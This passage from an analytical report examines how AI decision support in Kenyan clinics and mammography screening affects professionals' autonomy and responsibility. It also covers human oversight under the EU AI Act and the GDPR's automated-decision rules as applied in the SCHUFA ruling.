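Korom and colleagues describe AI Consult as "preserving clinician autonomy". Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers on the later randomized trial, said in the University of Birmingham's press release that the trial showed AI could work in real clinics without undermining autonomy. Clinicians remained free to disagree with red alerts, and they often did. But Agweyu and colleagues set out to measure treatment failure, the quality of notes, prescribing, patient satisfaction and safety. None of these outcomes shows whether clinicians felt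 the decisions were theirs.

Obong'o and colleagues interviewed 42 Penda staff, including 26 clinical officers, ten clinic managers and four nurses. Several answers bear on autonomy, though it was not one of the five themes they drew from the interviews. Seven people recalled being skeptical or afraid when the tool arrived, partly because they thought it might replace them. Training, support from colleagues and improvements to the tool eased these fears. One clinician said the tool made work easier but didn't remove "the need for clinical judgment and skills". Another said it offered suggestions without limiting one's thinking.

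These clinicians used the first version of the tool, which gave advice only when they clicked a button. Obong'o and colleagues mapped the choices this left to clinicians during a visit. The clinician decided whether to consult the tool, what kind of feedback to ask for, and whether to follow it. If the patient had tests, she decided whether to consult the tool again about the results and whether to use its treatment plan or write her own. Six of those interviewed used it only for complex or unclear cases, and ten used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made. The clinicians owned their decisions in all three senses, including the choice of which cases to get advice on.

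The background version removed that last choice, because the check now runs on every visit and a red alert requires a response. The favorable comments in the interviews therefore can't show how clinicians feel about alerts they didn't request. In the first version, 99.5% of clinicians' ratings were positive, but they rated only 31% of the tool's answers, all of which they had requested.

Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer who found the infant's heart murmur after an alert, gave the best available comment on the background version. She told NPR, in the report published by Michigan Public, that the tool was "like having a superior" who tells you when you could do better, and she meant this as praise. Her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to turn to, so supervision may be a welcome change from working alone. A senior doctor who has worked for years without a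 supervisor could hear the same comparison as a complaint.

A human superior who approves a treatment plan takes on some responsibility for it, and so, to a lesser degree, does a colleague who gives a second opinion. Thirteen of the people Obong'o and colleagues interviewed said the tool saved them time they had spent seeking colleagues' opinions. When software replaces a colleague, the clinician may get equally good advice, but nobody else in the clinic has agreed with her decision.

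### Answering for work that software has done

Automation separates judgment from responsibility most sharply. If a screening program for 100,000 women let a model like Vara's issue the normal results, the model would clear about 59,400 of them at the rates in PRAIM. Radiologists in PRAIM's control group found 2.3 cancers per 10,000 examinations that the model classed as normal, so about 14 of the cleared women would have a cancer that radiologists would have found. If one of them asked why her mammogram was judged normal, no radiologist could explain the decision, because none would have read it.

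Guggenberger and colleagues reviewed 19 papers and interviewed 13 experts about AI systems that hand tasks to people. They use Vara's approach as an example. They argue that when software decides whether to do a task or pass it on, it becomes accountable for the outcome in practice, but most legal systems hold that only people or organizations can be responsible. Someone else therefore has to take legal responsibility, possibly the person who receives the remaining tasks. A final human check would let that person answer for a judgment they actually made, but additional checking reduces the time a hospital saves.

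It would be fairer to hold the people who chose the threshold responsible. They made a judgment about thousands of cases at once, and they can explain it, for example by showing how many cancers they expected the model to miss. A radiologist who reads only the remaining cases has made no such judgment. If her name goes on every result anyway, she is answerable for model mistakes she had no chance to prevent.

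One of the experts, an IT manager, suggested a different solution, making people feel in control, or needed at certain points, even when they aren't. This might make them more willing to cooperate, but it would mislead professionals about what they had decided, and they might find out only when a patient complained. Several interviewees also said that people gladly accept tasks from an AI when they benefit from the arrangement, as in medical technology. The four cited for this were two founders of a healthcare startup and two researchers, so it is not evidence of what clinicians think.

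People who hand work to AI but remain answerable for it may find it hard to stop thinking about that work. *When AI works, employees worry* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) surveyed 642 employees who used AI for work at least once a week, in fields such as IT, finance, consulting and education. Health care was not among the fields listed. The employees first reported how much they relied on AI to do tasks they would otherwise have done themselves. Seven weeks later, they reported how much they thought about that work outside working hours, including whether it was going well, whether the output was good enough, what errors it might contain and whether they had lost control of it.

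The employees who relied more on AI also worried more (correlation 0.55), so reliance accounts for about 30% of the variation in worry. Those who worried more tended to dwell on work in the evening (0.45) and to feel less recovered for the next day (−0.35).

There are good reasons not to rely on these numbers. The study measured worry only in the second survey, so it can't show that reliance on AI came before the worry. People who give more work to AI also have more AI-assisted work to worry about. And the answers fit the study's statistical model almost perfectly, which is rare in real surveys.

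The employees also chose what to hand over and could check it whenever they liked, whereas a radiologist under selective automation may have no say in which cases the model handles and no routine way of seeing them. She might worry more for that reason, or she might worry less because she never thought of those cases as hers. If she never thought of them as hers, the hospital has a different problem because nobody feels responsible for them.

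### The question these studies didn't ask

None of these studies compared how responsible people felt for their decisions under selective and always-on advice. Hemmer and colleagues measured satisfaction and confidence, the interviews at Penda covered experiences with a single tool, and the survey of employees measured worry. Any claim that selective advice strengthens or weakens professionals' sense of responsibility is therefore an inference.

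Showing advice only on some cases could make professionals feel more or less responsible for their decisions. Hemmer and colleagues cite research in which employees felt more responsible for outcomes when a human supervisor delegated work to them, so a radiologist who gets a case because the model can't handle it might feel the same. Clinicians rated cases as slightly more difficult after abstention notices, which could be a sign of this but could equally mean that the cases seemed harder. With discrepancy prompts, a radiologist might feel more responsible because her first reading is on record, or less responsible because she expects the software to catch her mistakes. In the safety-net experiment, people searched less of the image when they knew a check would follow. This fits the second idea, but they may have searched less without feeling less responsible.

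Researchers could settle much of this in a trial by asking professionals, for a sample of their cases, how far the decision was their own and how far they should be blamed if it turned out to be wrong. The sample would need to include cases with a prompt, cases without one and, under automation, cases the model decided alone. The two answers could easily differ. A radiologist might say that a result the model issued wasn't her decision at all, yet expect to be blamed for it, just as radiologists seem to expect trouble when a file shows that they disagreed with the AI.

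### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

European law addresses these questions in two places. The first is the AI Act, whose *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. This duty does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Article 14 now takes effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and assisting judges. It takes effect on August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, which in the original Act included the law on medical devices.

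Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every result. The Act requires this kind of approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 14, a system could therefore clear mammograms by itself, provided that people monitor it and can step in. Vara's arrangement for returning a screening site to full human reading when its cancer detection or recall rate drifts is oversight of this type, but it applies to the whole site rather than to any one woman's result.

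The Act also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or reverse its output in a particular situation. With discrepancy prompts, they do this whenever they reject an alert. With allocation, they can do it only for cases they know about. A hospital would therefore need to let staff find and reopen cases the model had decided, for instance when a woman who received a normal result reports a lump.

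The Act also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which it describes as over-relying on a system's output. This clearly covers a doctor who follows a wrong prediction, but it may not cover one who misses a cancer because no alert appeared, since a blank screen may not count as output. A careful company would warn about both. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of this duty on the companies that provide AI and does too little about design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Working conditions matter a great deal under selective advice, because the hospital often determines how many cases a radiologist reads, how rare disease is among them and how much time she has for each.

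### When a score counts as a decision

The second source is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent, and the conditions for these exceptions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

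This rule can apply to a system that only produces a score, even if a person makes the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it unfavorable information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the lender decided. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the lender might have been unable to explain the score to the borrower, and the agency would not have had to.

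The ruling changes little for cases that a model decides alone, because no person is involved in them. It is still uncertain whether a normal screening result affects a woman significantly enough. The argument that it does is probably stronger than it first appears, since she gets no further tests, but a case about credit can't settle the question.

The ruling matters more when a person signs the model's confident results. If radiologists approve nearly all of them without opening the images, the model's score could count as the decision, in which case the hospital couldn't rely on the signature to show that a person had decided. But a high rate of agreement wouldn't prove that the score was the decision, because a radiologist who reads every image carefully will also agree with an accurate model most of the time.

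Discrepancy prompts make it much easier to tell whether the radiologist or the score decided a case, because the software records her conclusion before any alert appears. If she called the mammogram normal and kept that reading after an alert, the score clearly didn't decide the case. The record also shows when she changed her reading, and a hospital whose staff changed theirs after every alert would have reason to ask whether they were still deciding. Under abstention and always-on advice, the radiologist usually sees the prediction first, so the hospital would have to ask her to record a provisional reading beforehand to have the same evidence.
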